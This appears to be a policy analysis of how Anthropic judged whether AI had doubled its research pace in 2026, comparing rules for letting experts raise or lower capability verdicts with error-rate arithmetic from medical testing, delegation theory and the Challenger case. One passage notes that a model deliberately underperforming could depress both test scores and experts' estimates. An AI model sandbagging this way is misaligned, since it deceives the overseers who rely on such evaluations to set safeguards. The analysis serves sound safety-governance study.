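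Later evidence mostly supports the verdict. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having all the staff work four times as fast, and even that speedup could leave overall progress well short of doubling. METR later studied Anthropic's pace of progress in depth. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration in autumn 2026 to AI but thought that other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025, according to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Much of the work on Mythos Preview probably took place around late 2025, which fits Anthropic's explanation.

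### August 2026: slightly less than double

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) came after the July revision of the threshold and covered models up to July 15. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's main software. Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two.

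METR also read the private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From the report's own figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, meaning that a year's progress would once have taken nearly two years. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

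In its review, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from these models had been low. It thought it plausible, but not necessarily probable, that the models had crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it by July 15.

METR published the review alongside a broader assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. From August 12 to October 29, Anthropic gave a small METR team staffing figures, internal training data and scores for unreleased models, and the team interviewed about 15 employees. METR did not try the unreleased models itself. Most of its staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. They were confident that faster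 growth in training computing power did not explain the speedup.

The estimate depends on how one analyses the data and which models one includes. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are treated, and 1.4 if the comparison includes other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's own estimates that autumn had been at least 1.5 in one system card and about 1.7 in another, and that adding the newest internal models raised the figure to about 1.9.

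Another disagreement concerns the shape of the trend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that the data also fit a single jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate. Suppose an index normally rises ten points a year. If it jumps four points and otherwise climbs at 1.6 times the usual rate, it ends the year 20 points higher, as if the pace had doubled. But the next year it rises only 16 points unless it jumps again. Anthropic's threshold requires a trend that seems likely to lead to further acceleration, and a single jump is poor evidence of that.

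Cotra interpreted METR's assessment the opposite way and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by November. As partial support, she cited informal reports from Anthropic's staff that internal models made them about twelve times as productive, close to what she estimated a doubled pace would require. METR's doubts about self-reports also apply to that figure.

Outsiders are unlikely to be able to determine whether the August verdict was right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove information that could help other developers speed up. If the verdict was wrong, it was probably wrong by a small margin.

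### November 2026: reached on expectation

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, and Zinner compared the three versions of its prospectus, each of which described the threshold differently. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened, and said that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. On November 2, it admitted that such a delay had already occurred and warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the second amendment, on November 10, it announced that it had determined that the threshold was met, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

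In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic instead wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing the research staff.

The two statements are compatible. The policy counts a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects, so the company can meet the threshold because of models it has not yet built. There is a good reason to allow this, since benchmarks measure finished models, and the research behind them is months old by the time anyone tests them. A developer that waited for the index to show a doubling would apply its safeguards late, and Anthropic had just conceded that it had been late before.

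A forecast is harder to check than a measurement, though. The prospectus does not specify which future models Anthropic meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR listed forecasts for future models among what the redactions kept it from communicating. By November 12, Zinner had found no separate announcement of the determination on Anthropic's news or policy pages, although the company had promised further reports.

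It is also unclear what the determination commits Anthropic to. The policy's firmer commitments apply to a model over the threshold, and Anthropic had said its newest released model was not. The company wrote that it was still assessing the data and working out the implications.

Whether the verdict was right depends mostly on models that did not yet exist. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the following year, which favours Anthropic's forecast, but the lower estimates of 1.4 and 1.63 count against it.

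### The four verdicts under each rule

Anthropic's procedure let its decision-makers raise or lower a determination, so what it decided is also the result under the two-way rule. The results under the other rules depend partly on what a score above the cutoff means, so the first two determinations have two rows each.

| Determination | Tests alone | No overrides | Two-way (actual) | Upward-only |
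|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, if passing the cutoffs settles nothing | No verdict | Whatever the default is | Not reached | Not reached, unless the default is cautious |
| Opus 4.6, if passing the cutoffs means "reached" | Reached | Reached | Not reached | Reached |
| Mythos Preview, if acceleration settles nothing | No verdict | Whatever the default is | Not reached | Not reached, unless the default is cautious |
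| Mythos Preview, if acceleration means "reached" | Reached | Reached | Not reached | Reached |
| August report | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |
| November prospectus | Not reached | Not reached | Reached | Reached |

None of the four determinations was clearly a downgrade. The February and April verdicts were downgrades only if passing a cutoff, or finding an acceleration, was enough to establish "reached". Anthropic's description of its tests suggests it was not enough. Anthropic designed the research tasks to rule out the capability in weak models, and anything above the cutoff needed more scrutiny. It also planned to investigate any acceleration before drawing a conclusion. On that reading, its experts decided a question the tests had left open, and an upward-only rule would not have stopped them.

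A company could adopt the stricter reading, but the rule would then have given the same answer for every new model. Opus 4.5 had already passed the cutoff on the second set of tasks, so Anthropic would have had to declare the old threshold reached before Opus 4.6 existed. If Anthropic had carried the same tests over to the new threshold, it would have reached the same verdict for Mythos Preview, and again in August. On the evidence so far, at least the first two verdicts would have been false alarms. By November, people would have learned nothing new from a declaration that the threshold had been reached.

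The first false alarm would have had little effect under the old threshold, because Anthropic met that threshold's requirements anyway. Under the new threshold, a false alarm could lead to much more monitoring and possibly a delay.

An upward-only rule would also not have blocked some of the judgments that did the most to lower these verdicts. In February, the important step was revising the number of positive survey answers from five to none. A rule that protected the survey answers from downward revision would have left the count at five out of 16. Even that count might not have changed the outcome, because Anthropic had set no cutoff for the survey and expected a model over the threshold to receive many positive answers across most or all areas of its work.

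The April determination depended mainly on why progress had sped up. Because the threshold considers the cause of an acceleration as well as its size, experts can keep a model below it by attributing the acceleration to something other than AI, whatever the index shows. An upward-only rule could prevent this only if the developer presumed that AI was responsible for any acceleration above a certain size. That presumption would probably have been wrong for Mythos Preview, but it would have been more likely to be right by October, when METR thought AI was responsible for most of the speedup.

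In the August case, Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. The figure was already below two, so this opinion did not affect the result, which is "not reached" under all three rules. If METR's calculation had come to 2.03 instead of 1.97, the same opinion would have been grounds for a downgrade, which the upward-only rule would have forbidden. An uncertain estimate can easily move that far. Anthropic also had not chosen in advance which indicator would decide the result, and because the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, that choice could have determined it.

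The August case also shows how the upward-only rule differs from the "cannot rule out" standard, though the two often give the same result. Under the upward-only rule, someone with authority has to conclude that the model has reached the threshold, and most of the relevant researchers leaned against that conclusion. The "cannot rule out" standard requires only that nobody can exclude the possibility. Anthropic had written privately that it might plausibly have exceeded a factor of two, so under this standard it would have had to treat the threshold as reached three months before it declared the threshold met.

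The November determination is the only one of the four that looks like an upward override. Anthropic said it did not rest on what the company had observed from current models, so the measurements alone had apparently not been enough. The forecast was a judgment that went beyond the test results, though one could object that a forecast is not an override, because the policy names expectation as one way to meet the threshold. Under a ban on all overrides, Anthropic would have had to wait for the measured pace to double. An upward-only rule would have let it act in November, and would also let it withdraw the determination later if the forecast failed, provided the tests still came out as "not reached".

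## What an upward-only rule does to misses and false alarms

Four determinations are too few to show how often a rule leads to mistakes, and the right answer for some of them is still in dispute. But if we assume how often the tests and the experts err, we can calculate the error rates of every regime. Doctors have long used the same arithmetic to decide what to do when two tests for one disease conflict.

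### Two tests for one disease

A doctor with two test results can diagnose the disease if either is positive, or only if both are. The first rule, known as "believe the positive", works like an upward-only rule in which the experts are the second test. Requiring both results to be positive works like a downward-only rule.

Suppose the first test misses a share m₁ of the sick patients and raises false alarms on a share f₁ of the healthy ones, and the second test's rates are m₂ and f₂. Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, derive the error rates of the either-or rule for tests that err independently. In terms of misses and false alarms, they are:

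- Miss rate = m₁ × m₂
- False alarm rate = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂)

The rule misses a sick patient only if both tests do, but it raises a false alarm if either test does. In one of their examples, three COVID-19 antigen tests each miss between 25% and 32% of infected patients with symptoms. If a positive result on any of the three counts, the combination misses only 2.5%. Its false alarm rate is only 1.3%, because none of the three tests has a rate above 1%.

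The exact figures depend on whether the two tests are independent, but in every case the either-or rule misses no more patients than the test with fewer misses and raises at least as many false alarms as the test with more false alarms. This is because adding a second test can only turn negative results into positive ones. An upward override likewise can only turn "not reached" into "reached", which either corrects a miss or creates a false alarm.

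This guarantee depends on the tests staying the same. A developer that knows its experts can't lower a verdict might choose more lenient cutoffs. If that raised the tests' miss rate from 30% to 60%, and the experts caught half of the misses, the final miss rate would be 30%, the same as with the original tests and no experts.

### Error rates in an invented example

Suppose a developer's tests miss 30% of the models that have reached the threshold and give a false alarm on 10% of those that have not. Experts then review each result. They raise half of the missed cases to "reached", but also 15% of the correct "not reached" verdicts.

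Under an upward-only rule, the miss rate falls from 30% to 15%. The tests correctly clear 90% of the models below the threshold, but the experts wrongly raise 15% of those, which increases the false alarm rate from 10% to 23.5%.

Now suppose the developer also allows downgrades, and the experts lower 60% of the tests' false alarms and 20% of their true alarms. The false alarm rate falls by six points to 17.5%. But the tests had correctly flagged 70% of the models over the threshold, and lowering 20% of those adds 14 points to the miss rate, which rises to 29%.

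The table also shows the number of errors in 1,000 determinations if 20% of the models have reached the threshold.

| Regime | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Misses per 1,000 models | False alarms per 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overrides | 30% | 10% | 60 | 80 |
| Two-way | 29% | 17.5% | 58 | 140 |
| Upward-only | 15% | 23.5% | 30 | 188 |
| Downward-only | 44% | 4% | 88 | 32 |

Under the two-way rule, the developer ends up with almost as many misses as if it had never asked the experts, and with 60 more false alarms. The experts catch 50% of the tests' misses, but they also lower 20% of the true alarms. Because the tests produce more than twice as many true alarms as misses, the experts create nearly as many new misses as they catch.

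The rules also change how reliable each verdict is. With no overrides, 64% of "reached" verdicts are correct. Under the upward-only rule, 47% are (170 out of 358), and if just 5% of the models had reached the threshold, 16% would be. "Not reached" verdicts become more reliable, with the share that are wrong falling from 7.7% to 4.7%. An upward-only rule therefore suits a developer that mainly needs to trust "not reached" verdicts, but a "reached" verdict under it is weak evidence that the model has the capability.

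### When the experts and the tests make the same mistakes

Under the two-way rule the experts' opinion always decides, so the 29% miss rate and 17.5% false alarm rate are also the experts' own. If their errors were independent of the tests' errors, the either-or formulas would give an upward-only miss rate of 8.7% (30% × 29%) and a false alarm rate of 25.75%. The actual rates in the example are 15% and 23.5%, both closer to the tests' own rates, because the experts tend to make the same mistakes as the tests. They recognise 80% of the models over the threshold that the tests caught, but only 50% of those that the tests missed. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the same pattern in medicine, where a second test catches fewer of the cases that the first one missed if the two tests tend to agree.

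Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, show how to adjust for this. If ρ is the correlation between the two sources' errors on models over the threshold, the miss rate under the either-or rule becomes:

m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

The rule's false alarm rate falls by a matching term, with the false alarm rates in place of the miss rates. In the example, the correlation is about 0.30 for misses and 0.20 for false alarms. If the errors overlapped as much as the miss and false alarm rates allow, the upward-only rule would give 29% misses and 17.5% false alarms. The experts would then reduce the developer's misses by one percentage point and add 7.5 points of false alarms.

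Fanshawe and colleagues also compare the formula with data from patients who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. A single test missed one of the ten cancers and gave a false alarm for 9.9% of the 1,299 patients without cancer. If the errors had been independent, counting either positive result would have lowered the miss rate to 1% and raised the false alarm rate to 18.9%. In fact, the second test missed the same cancer as the first, so the miss rate stayed at 10%, while the false alarm rate rose to only 13.6%. Ten cancers are too few to draw firm conclusions about misses, but the false alarms clearly overlapped more than independent errors would have.

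Breast cancer screening provides a larger sample, with human judges. Duijm, Louwman and colleagues (2009), in *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, followed 106,093 Dutch mammograms for two years. A single radiologist caught 63.9% of the cancers. Referring every woman whom either of two radiologists found suspicious would have raised this to 68.8%, catching 38 more cancers and adding 120 false alarms. If the second radiologist had missed cancers at the same rate as the first but independently, the two together would have caught 87%. The second radiologists could see the first one's opinion, though they tried not to look, and this may have made their errors more alike.

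Adding a pair of radiographers (the staff who take the images) to a single radiologist would have raised detection more than adding a second radiologist, to 75.2%. But it would also have raised the share of women referred from 1.24% to 1.96%, compared with 1.39% for the second radiologist. The radiographers' different training may have led them to notice different things, but they may also have been more willing to refer.

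An AI developer's experts probably share many of the tests' errors. They often form their opinions from the same scores and transcripts, and a model that deliberately underperforms could lower both its scores and the experts' estimates of its capability. Experts with separate evidence, such as months of using the model in their own research, would catch more of the tests' misses. If they were no more accurate overall, they would also add more false alarms, because fewer of their mistakes would be ones the tests had already made.

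### The cost test for allowing downgrades

In the invented example, allowing downgrades adds 28 misses and removes 48 false alarms per 1,000 models. The upward-only rule therefore does less harm than the two-way rule if one miss is more than about 1.7 times (48/28) as harmful as one false alarm.

The same comparison works for any set of downgrades. Let w be the share of them that are wrong, C_M the cost of a miss, and C_F the cost of a false alarm. Allowing a downgrade costs w × C_M on average, because a wrong one creates a miss. Forbidding it costs (1 − w) × C_F, because a correct one would have removed a false alarm. Allowing downgrades is cheaper if:

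w < C_F / (C_F + C_M)

In the example, 28 of the 76 downgrades are wrong, so w is 37%. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the limit on w is 50% and the developer should allow downgrades. If a miss is ten times as bad, the limit is 1 in 11, or about 9%. To meet that limit while still correcting 60% of the tests' false alarms, the experts could wrongly lower only about 3% of the true alarms, instead of 20%.

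Doctors use the same formula to decide how likely a disease has to be before they treat it. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, trace it to work by Pauker and Kassirer almost 50 years earlier. In machine learning, *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits Elkan with a version for programs that sort records into two classes. When doctors fail to treat a disease, the medical version counts only the extra harm compared with treating, since some patients do badly either way. C_M should likewise include only the harm that the stronger safeguards would have prevented.

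This formula is hard to apply because nobody can reliably say how bad a miss would be. Nixon and colleagues suggest working backwards from the probability to how bad a miss would have to be. In their example, a healthy woman has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and a 6% chance of developing them. Antibiotics are worthwhile only if failing to treat her would be at least 16 times as bad as treating her needlessly (94 ÷ 6). They doubt that it would be, and recommend waiting. A developer could similarly estimate w, the share of its downgrades that are wrong, and ask whether a miss is more than (1 − w)/w times as bad as a false alarm. That question is often much easier than estimating how harmful a catastrophe would be, because a rough answer may be enough.

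Whether a ban on downgrades is worthwhile depends on the share of models that have reached the threshold, even if the experts' skill stays the same. If the share is 5%, only 11% of the downgrades in the example are wrong, and a ban is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about eight times as bad as a false alarm. At a share of 50%, 70% of the downgrades are wrong, and a ban is worthwhile even if a miss is only half as bad as a false alarm. The case for a ban therefore strengthens as models approach the threshold. Since w has to come from experience, a developer also needs a way to find out afterwards which downgrades were wrong, as researchers in other fields have done for human overrides of scores.

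Conversely, an upward override is worthwhile if the chance that the model has reached the threshold is above C_F / (C_F + C_M). The experts in the example raise 138 verdicts per 1,000 models and are right about 30 of them, or 22%, so their overrides are worthwhile only if a miss costs more than 3.6 times as much as a false alarm. The next table gives the total cost per 1,000 models, counting each false alarm as one unit.

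| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | No overrides | Two-way | Upward-only | Downward-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 198 | 218 | **120** |
| 3 | **260** | 314 | 278 | 296 |
| 10 | 680 | 720 | **488** | 912 |

The upward-only rule is better than the two-way rule when a miss is more than 1.7 times as bad as a false alarm, but between 1.7 and 3.6 the developer would do better still to ignore the experts. The two-way rule is not the best option at any ratio. The models that these experts lower are more likely to have reached the threshold (37%) than the models they raise (22%), so no single standard of caution could justify both kinds of override. That conclusion holds whatever share of models has reached the threshold.

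More careful experts would reverse that result. If they lowered 5% of the true alarms instead of 20%, only 13% of their downgrades would be wrong. The two-way rule would then do the least harm of the four if a miss were between 3.6 and about 6.9 times as bad as a false alarm. Above that range, the upward-only rule would again do the least harm.

### How many people it should take to raise a verdict

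So far the experts have acted as a single judge. In practice, a developer also has to decide who may raise a verdict, and the false alarm rate depends heavily on that choice. Suppose any one of 16 people can raise it, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking that a model below the threshold has reached it, independently of the others. The chance that none of them makes this mistake is 0.95 to the power of 16, or 44%, so the chance of a false alarm is 56%.

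Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analyse this problem in general terms in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. If any member of a group can take an action alone, the most enthusiastic member decides whether it happens. If each of N members has a probability p of wrongly favouring the action, the chance that someone goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. In their model, this happens even though everyone wants the best for the group and makes an unbiased estimate of the action's value, with some random error. If the action is harmful by an amount equal to the typical size of those errors, there is about a 50% chance that someone in a group of four will take it.

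The same thing happens in reverse when any one member can block an action. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Under an upward-only rule that lets any expert raise a verdict, each expert can veto a verdict of "not reached".

One remedy is for each person to correct for the unilateralist's curse. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, notes that people who can each block a project should raise their estimates of its benefits. An expert who is about to raise a verdict alone should likewise ask why the other 15 have not. Suppose that each of the 16 has a 20% chance of recognising a model over the threshold that the tests missed, and a 5% chance of wrongly suspecting one below it. Exactly one person will speak up for 11% of the models over the threshold and for 37% of those below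 it. A lone objection is therefore evidence that the model has not reached the threshold, because more people would usually have objected if it had.

This reasoning works only if the other 15 have seen the same evidence and would have spoken up. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought nobody should. The other 15 may also keep quiet because they are busy or afraid of delaying a release, in which case their silence is weak evidence.

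Another remedy is a quorum, a minimum number of people who must agree before the verdict changes. The table covers models whose test result was "not reached" and uses the same 5% and 20% rates.

| People needed to raise the verdict | Models below the threshold wrongly raised | Models over the threshold correctly raised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 97% |
| 2 | 19% | 86% |
| 3 | 4% | 65% |
| 9 (a majority) | almost none | 0.1% |

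Requiring three people instead of one removes more than nine-tenths of the wrongful raises and keeps about two-thirds of the correct ones. The best number again depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. With the tests from the earlier example and 20% of models over the threshold, a model that exactly two people want to raise has an 11% chance of being over it. Acting on two objections is then worthwhile if a miss is more than about eight times as bad as a false alarm. Acting on a single objection is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 40 times as bad.

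Bostrom and colleagues suggest a majority vote as one way to lift the curse, but here it would make the experts useless, because most of them fail to recognise a real case. Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2019) explain in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* that a large group becomes more accurate in both directions only if the required share of votes is above each person's false alarm rate and below each person's chance of recognising a real case. In this example, the share must be between 5% and 20%. Three votes out of 16, or just under 19%, is within that range, and a majority is far above it.

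Quorums offer much less protection against shared mistakes. If one model in 20 looked alarming enough to mislead all 16 people, and nobody was ever wrong about the others, each person would still have a false alarm rate of 5%, and so would the group, whether it required one person or all 16 to raise a determination.

Anthropic's February survey suggests that such mistakes are a real concern. If 16 employees each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly giving a positive answer, five or more would do so in fewer than one in 1,000 surveys. But five did so for Claude Opus 4.6, apparently in part because they had a different threshold in mind. A rule requiring three positive answers would have raised the determination.

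## Arguments for and against a one-way rule

A ban on downgrades makes sense if missing a capability is much worse than a false alarm, or if experts' downgrades would often be wrong. Nobody has measured either well for AI research, so supporters of an upward-only rule have to rely on indirect arguments. One is based on the harm a miss could do, and another on what the people deciding stand to gain. Critics reply that a determination should state what the developer believes, and that people who can't lower a verdict will find another way to get the result they want.

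### The cost of error and the standard of evidence

Inductive risk is the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) argues that scientists cannot avoid weighing this risk. They have to accept or reject hypotheses, but evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so they must decide when the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, people should demand much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

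A finding of "not reached" is like the claim about the drug. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should be more than 90% sure that a model is below the threshold before concluding that it is.

This argument supports a high standard for downgrades, but not a ban. Suppose the tests leave a developer 80% sure that a model is below the threshold, and experts who have used the model for months have evidence that should raise this to 97%. Their evidence meets the 90% standard, and nothing in Rudner's argument justifies ignoring it. A defender of the ban has to add either that expert judgment never meets the standard or that nobody can tell when it does. The first claim is hard to believe. The second is more plausible, because a confident expert with poor evidence may write much the same report as one with good evidence, and Anthropic conceded in April that it could not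 easily show outsiders the basis for its judgment about Claude Mythos Preview.

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extended Rudner's argument to decisions that scientists make well before they reach a conclusion. One of her examples is a 1978 study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Over the years, three groups of pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about how many contained tumours. The group sponsored by the paper industry, which released dioxin, found the fewest. A pathologist judging a borderline slide has to risk either a false positive or a false negative, and so does an engineer deciding whether a model's half-working solution counts as a success. An upward-only rule that covers only the final verdict does not constrain these earlier decisions.

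In her later book *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas added a limit that applies in both directions. The consequences of a mistake may affect how much evidence a person demands, but they are not themselves evidence. Neither a planned release date nor a fear of catastrophe is evidence of how capable a model is. An expert who raises a verdict therefore still needs some evidence about the model, though less than one who lowers it.

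### Precaution when every option carries a risk

A developer that adds unnecessary safeguards can remove them later, but it can't recall a stolen model. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed that when one option can't be undone and better information is expected, keeping the other options open has a value of its own, even for someone who isn't risk-averse.

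Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is over the threshold. A miss would cause 20 units of harm. Unnecessary strong safeguards would cause 5 units if kept permanently and 1 if kept for three months, by which time the developer expects to know whether the model needs them. The expected harm is 2 units with weaker safeguards (10% of 20), 4.5 with permanent strong ones (90% of 5), and 0.9 with strong ones for three months (90% of 1). The developer should therefore start with strong safeguards for three months.

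The saving depends on being able to remove the safeguards. Suppose the evidence that arrives after three months comes from staff observations of the model, and the test result is still "reached". A strict upward-only rule then requires the developer to keep the safeguards until someone builds a better test. If nobody does, the expected cost goes back up to 4.5, and the developer would have done better to use weaker safeguards from the start. Irreversibility is therefore a good reason for provisional caution, but a poor reason to bar expert judgment from ever lowering a determination.

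It is also unclear how reversible a miss would be. A developer that discovers its mistake can tighten its controls, unless someone has already stolen the model or the developer has lost track of what its AI systems are doing. Anthropic warns in its prospectus, as quoted by Zinner, that using Claude to speed up its own work might cause the company to "lose visibility across certain processes" that people would then struggle to understand and control.

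The precautionary principle, a more general version of the same idea, recommends acting against a serious threat even when the evidence for it is uncertain. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein objected that the principle, taken strictly, forbids every option. For example, banning a new drug may protect patients from side effects, but it may also let them die of the disease. If a small chance of serious harm is enough to rule out an option, it rules out both approving the drug and banning it. People who think the principle gives clear advice are usually looking at only some of the risks.

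Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. A needless pause might therefore contribute to the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. The argument suits a company that wants to continue development, but this is not evidence that it is wrong.

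Steel replied to Sunstein in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He argued that a usable version of the principle has to specify how serious a harm must be, how much evidence of it there must be, and what precaution to take. It must also be consistent, meaning that its standard of harm and evidence must not rule out the precaution it recommends. If several precautions pass this test, the least burdensome is preferable.

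Some safeguards pass Steel's test more easily than others. Keeping comprehensive logs of AI development work passes easily, since it is hard to describe a credible way for this to cause a catastrophe. An indefinite pause may fail, because the evidence that it would help reckless competitors could be about as good as the evidence that the model is dangerous. A developer could therefore reasonably adopt an upward-only rule for verdicts that lead to more monitoring but hesitate to adopt one for verdicts that lead to long delays. The ban on downgrades is also a precaution, so its defenders have to explain why a less restrictive one, such as a very high standard for downgrades, wouldn't be enough.

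Sunstein still accepted a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as people also consider the risks of the precautions themselves. Automated AI research may well pose a risk of this kind.

### The Challenger teleconference

The decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger is a case of a reversed burden of proof. On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, recommended against launching the next morning. They feared that cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the rockets' joints, and advised waiting until the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer, the temperature on the coldest earlier launch. After NASA managers challenged this in a teleconference, Thiokol's managers conferred privately and the company recommended launching. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into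 the flight, killing all seven people on board.

The *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) supports the usual account that the burden of proof was reversed the night before the launch. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, testified that the engineers had been expected to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, said the company had always had to show that it was ready to fly, but that night it had to show that it wasn't. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their recommendation at NASA's urging, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer.

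The record also contains a defence of the managers. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch criterion the night before a launch. The engineers' evidence also looked weak, because hot gas had leaked past the seals on a flight at 75°F as well as on the one at 53°F.

The commission found a much clearer pattern when it included the flights without damage. The O-rings had shown signs of damage on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, but on all four flights at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include the four coldest would be only about 0.3%. Thiokol and NASA had data that might have met even an ordinary standard of proof, but nobody put it together that evening. Because the evidence they did discuss was inconclusive, the decision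 to launch depended on which side had to prove its case.

The Challenger launch is a strong example of why the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to go ahead. It supports an upward-only rule less well, because the managers overruled a limit of 53°F that the engineers had proposed after seeing the forecast, not a test whose cutoff had been fixed in advance. To stop the launch, such a rule would have had to let the engineers set a new limit at the last minute and forbid their managers to withdraw it. People also remember Challenger because it ended in disaster, and they seldom hear of launches that engineers wrongly opposed. Waiting for warmer weather would probably have caused a short delay, whereas a false alarm about AI research could last for months.

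### Staff who gain from a release

People who work for an AI developer often gain when it releases a model. They may own shares in the company, and they have usually spent months on the model. If a verdict of "reached" could delay the release, they have a reason to prefer "not reached" and may favour it without noticing.

Economists study this kind of problem as delegation. A principal, such as a company's board, has to rely on an agent who is better informed but wants something slightly different. The principal can't pay the agent to be honest, but it can limit which decisions the agent may make. Holmström set out the problem in *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984), and Melumad and Shibano (1991) solved simple cases in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*. When the direction of the agent's bias is known, it is often best to let the agent choose freely up to a limit in that direction.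 Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal Delegation*, derived general conditions under which this is best. One of their applications is a price cap on a monopolist, which knows its costs better than the regulator does but always wants to charge more.

Suppose a board wants its staff to set the strength of a model's safeguards on a scale from 0 to 100. The staff know the ideal strength, which is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale, but they always prefer safeguards 20 points weaker (or 0 if the ideal is below 20). The board's loss is the square of the gap between the ideal strength and the chosen one.

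| What the board allows | Average loss |
|---|---|
| A fixed strength of 50 | 833 |
| Any strength | 347 |
| Any strength of at least 20 | 293 |

A minimum of 20 is the best possible rule here, because the staff would like to go below it whenever the ideal is less than 40, and the average ideal in those cases is 20. That minimum is much lower than 50, the board's best guess before it hears from the staff. If the test result is treated as that best guess, an upward-only rule sets the minimum at 50, and the staff will exceed it only when the ideal is above 70. The average loss is then 563, much higher than if the staff could choose any strength. So a known bias justifies some limit on downgrades, but not necessarily one at the test result. A higher minimum would be right if the staff's bias were larger or if overly weak safeguards did more harm than overly strong ones.

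With only two possible verdicts, the board cannot set a minimum between them. Suppose the board wants a verdict of "reached" when the chance that the model is over the threshold is at least 10%, but the staff want that verdict only when the chance is at least 20%. After an alarming test result, the staff's other evidence could put the chance anywhere from 5% to 60%, with each value equally likely. If the board allows downgrades, the staff will lower the verdict wrongly, by the board's standard, when the chance is between 10% and 20%. If it forbids them, the verdict will wrongly stay at "reached" when the chance is between 5% and 10%.

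The expected harm from a wrong verdict grows with its distance from 10%, so the total harm over each range grows with the square of its width. Allowing downgrades does four times as much harm as forbidding them (10² against 5²). But if the staff's cutoff for a verdict of "reached" were 12%, allowing downgrades would do less than a sixth as much harm as forbidding them (2² against 5²). The board should ban downgrades only if the staff's cutoff is above 15%.

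The model also gives the board a reason to let the same staff raise a verdict. They will do so only when they think the chance is at least 20%, and the board would always agree. An objection from someone who wants the release to go ahead is especially strong evidence. But after a reassuring test result, the staff will not object when they think the chance is between 10% and 20%, and an upward-only rule can't make them do so.

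### When the bias is unknown or runs the other way

This argument for a ban depends on knowing which way the staff lean. Some may gain from a verdict that a threshold has been reached. A company selling shares may want investors to believe its models speed up research, although it also has legal reasons to disclose risks. Safety staff may find it easier to get people and computing power after a threshold has been reached. Anyone who expects blame for a miss but not for a false alarm also has a reason to be too cautious.

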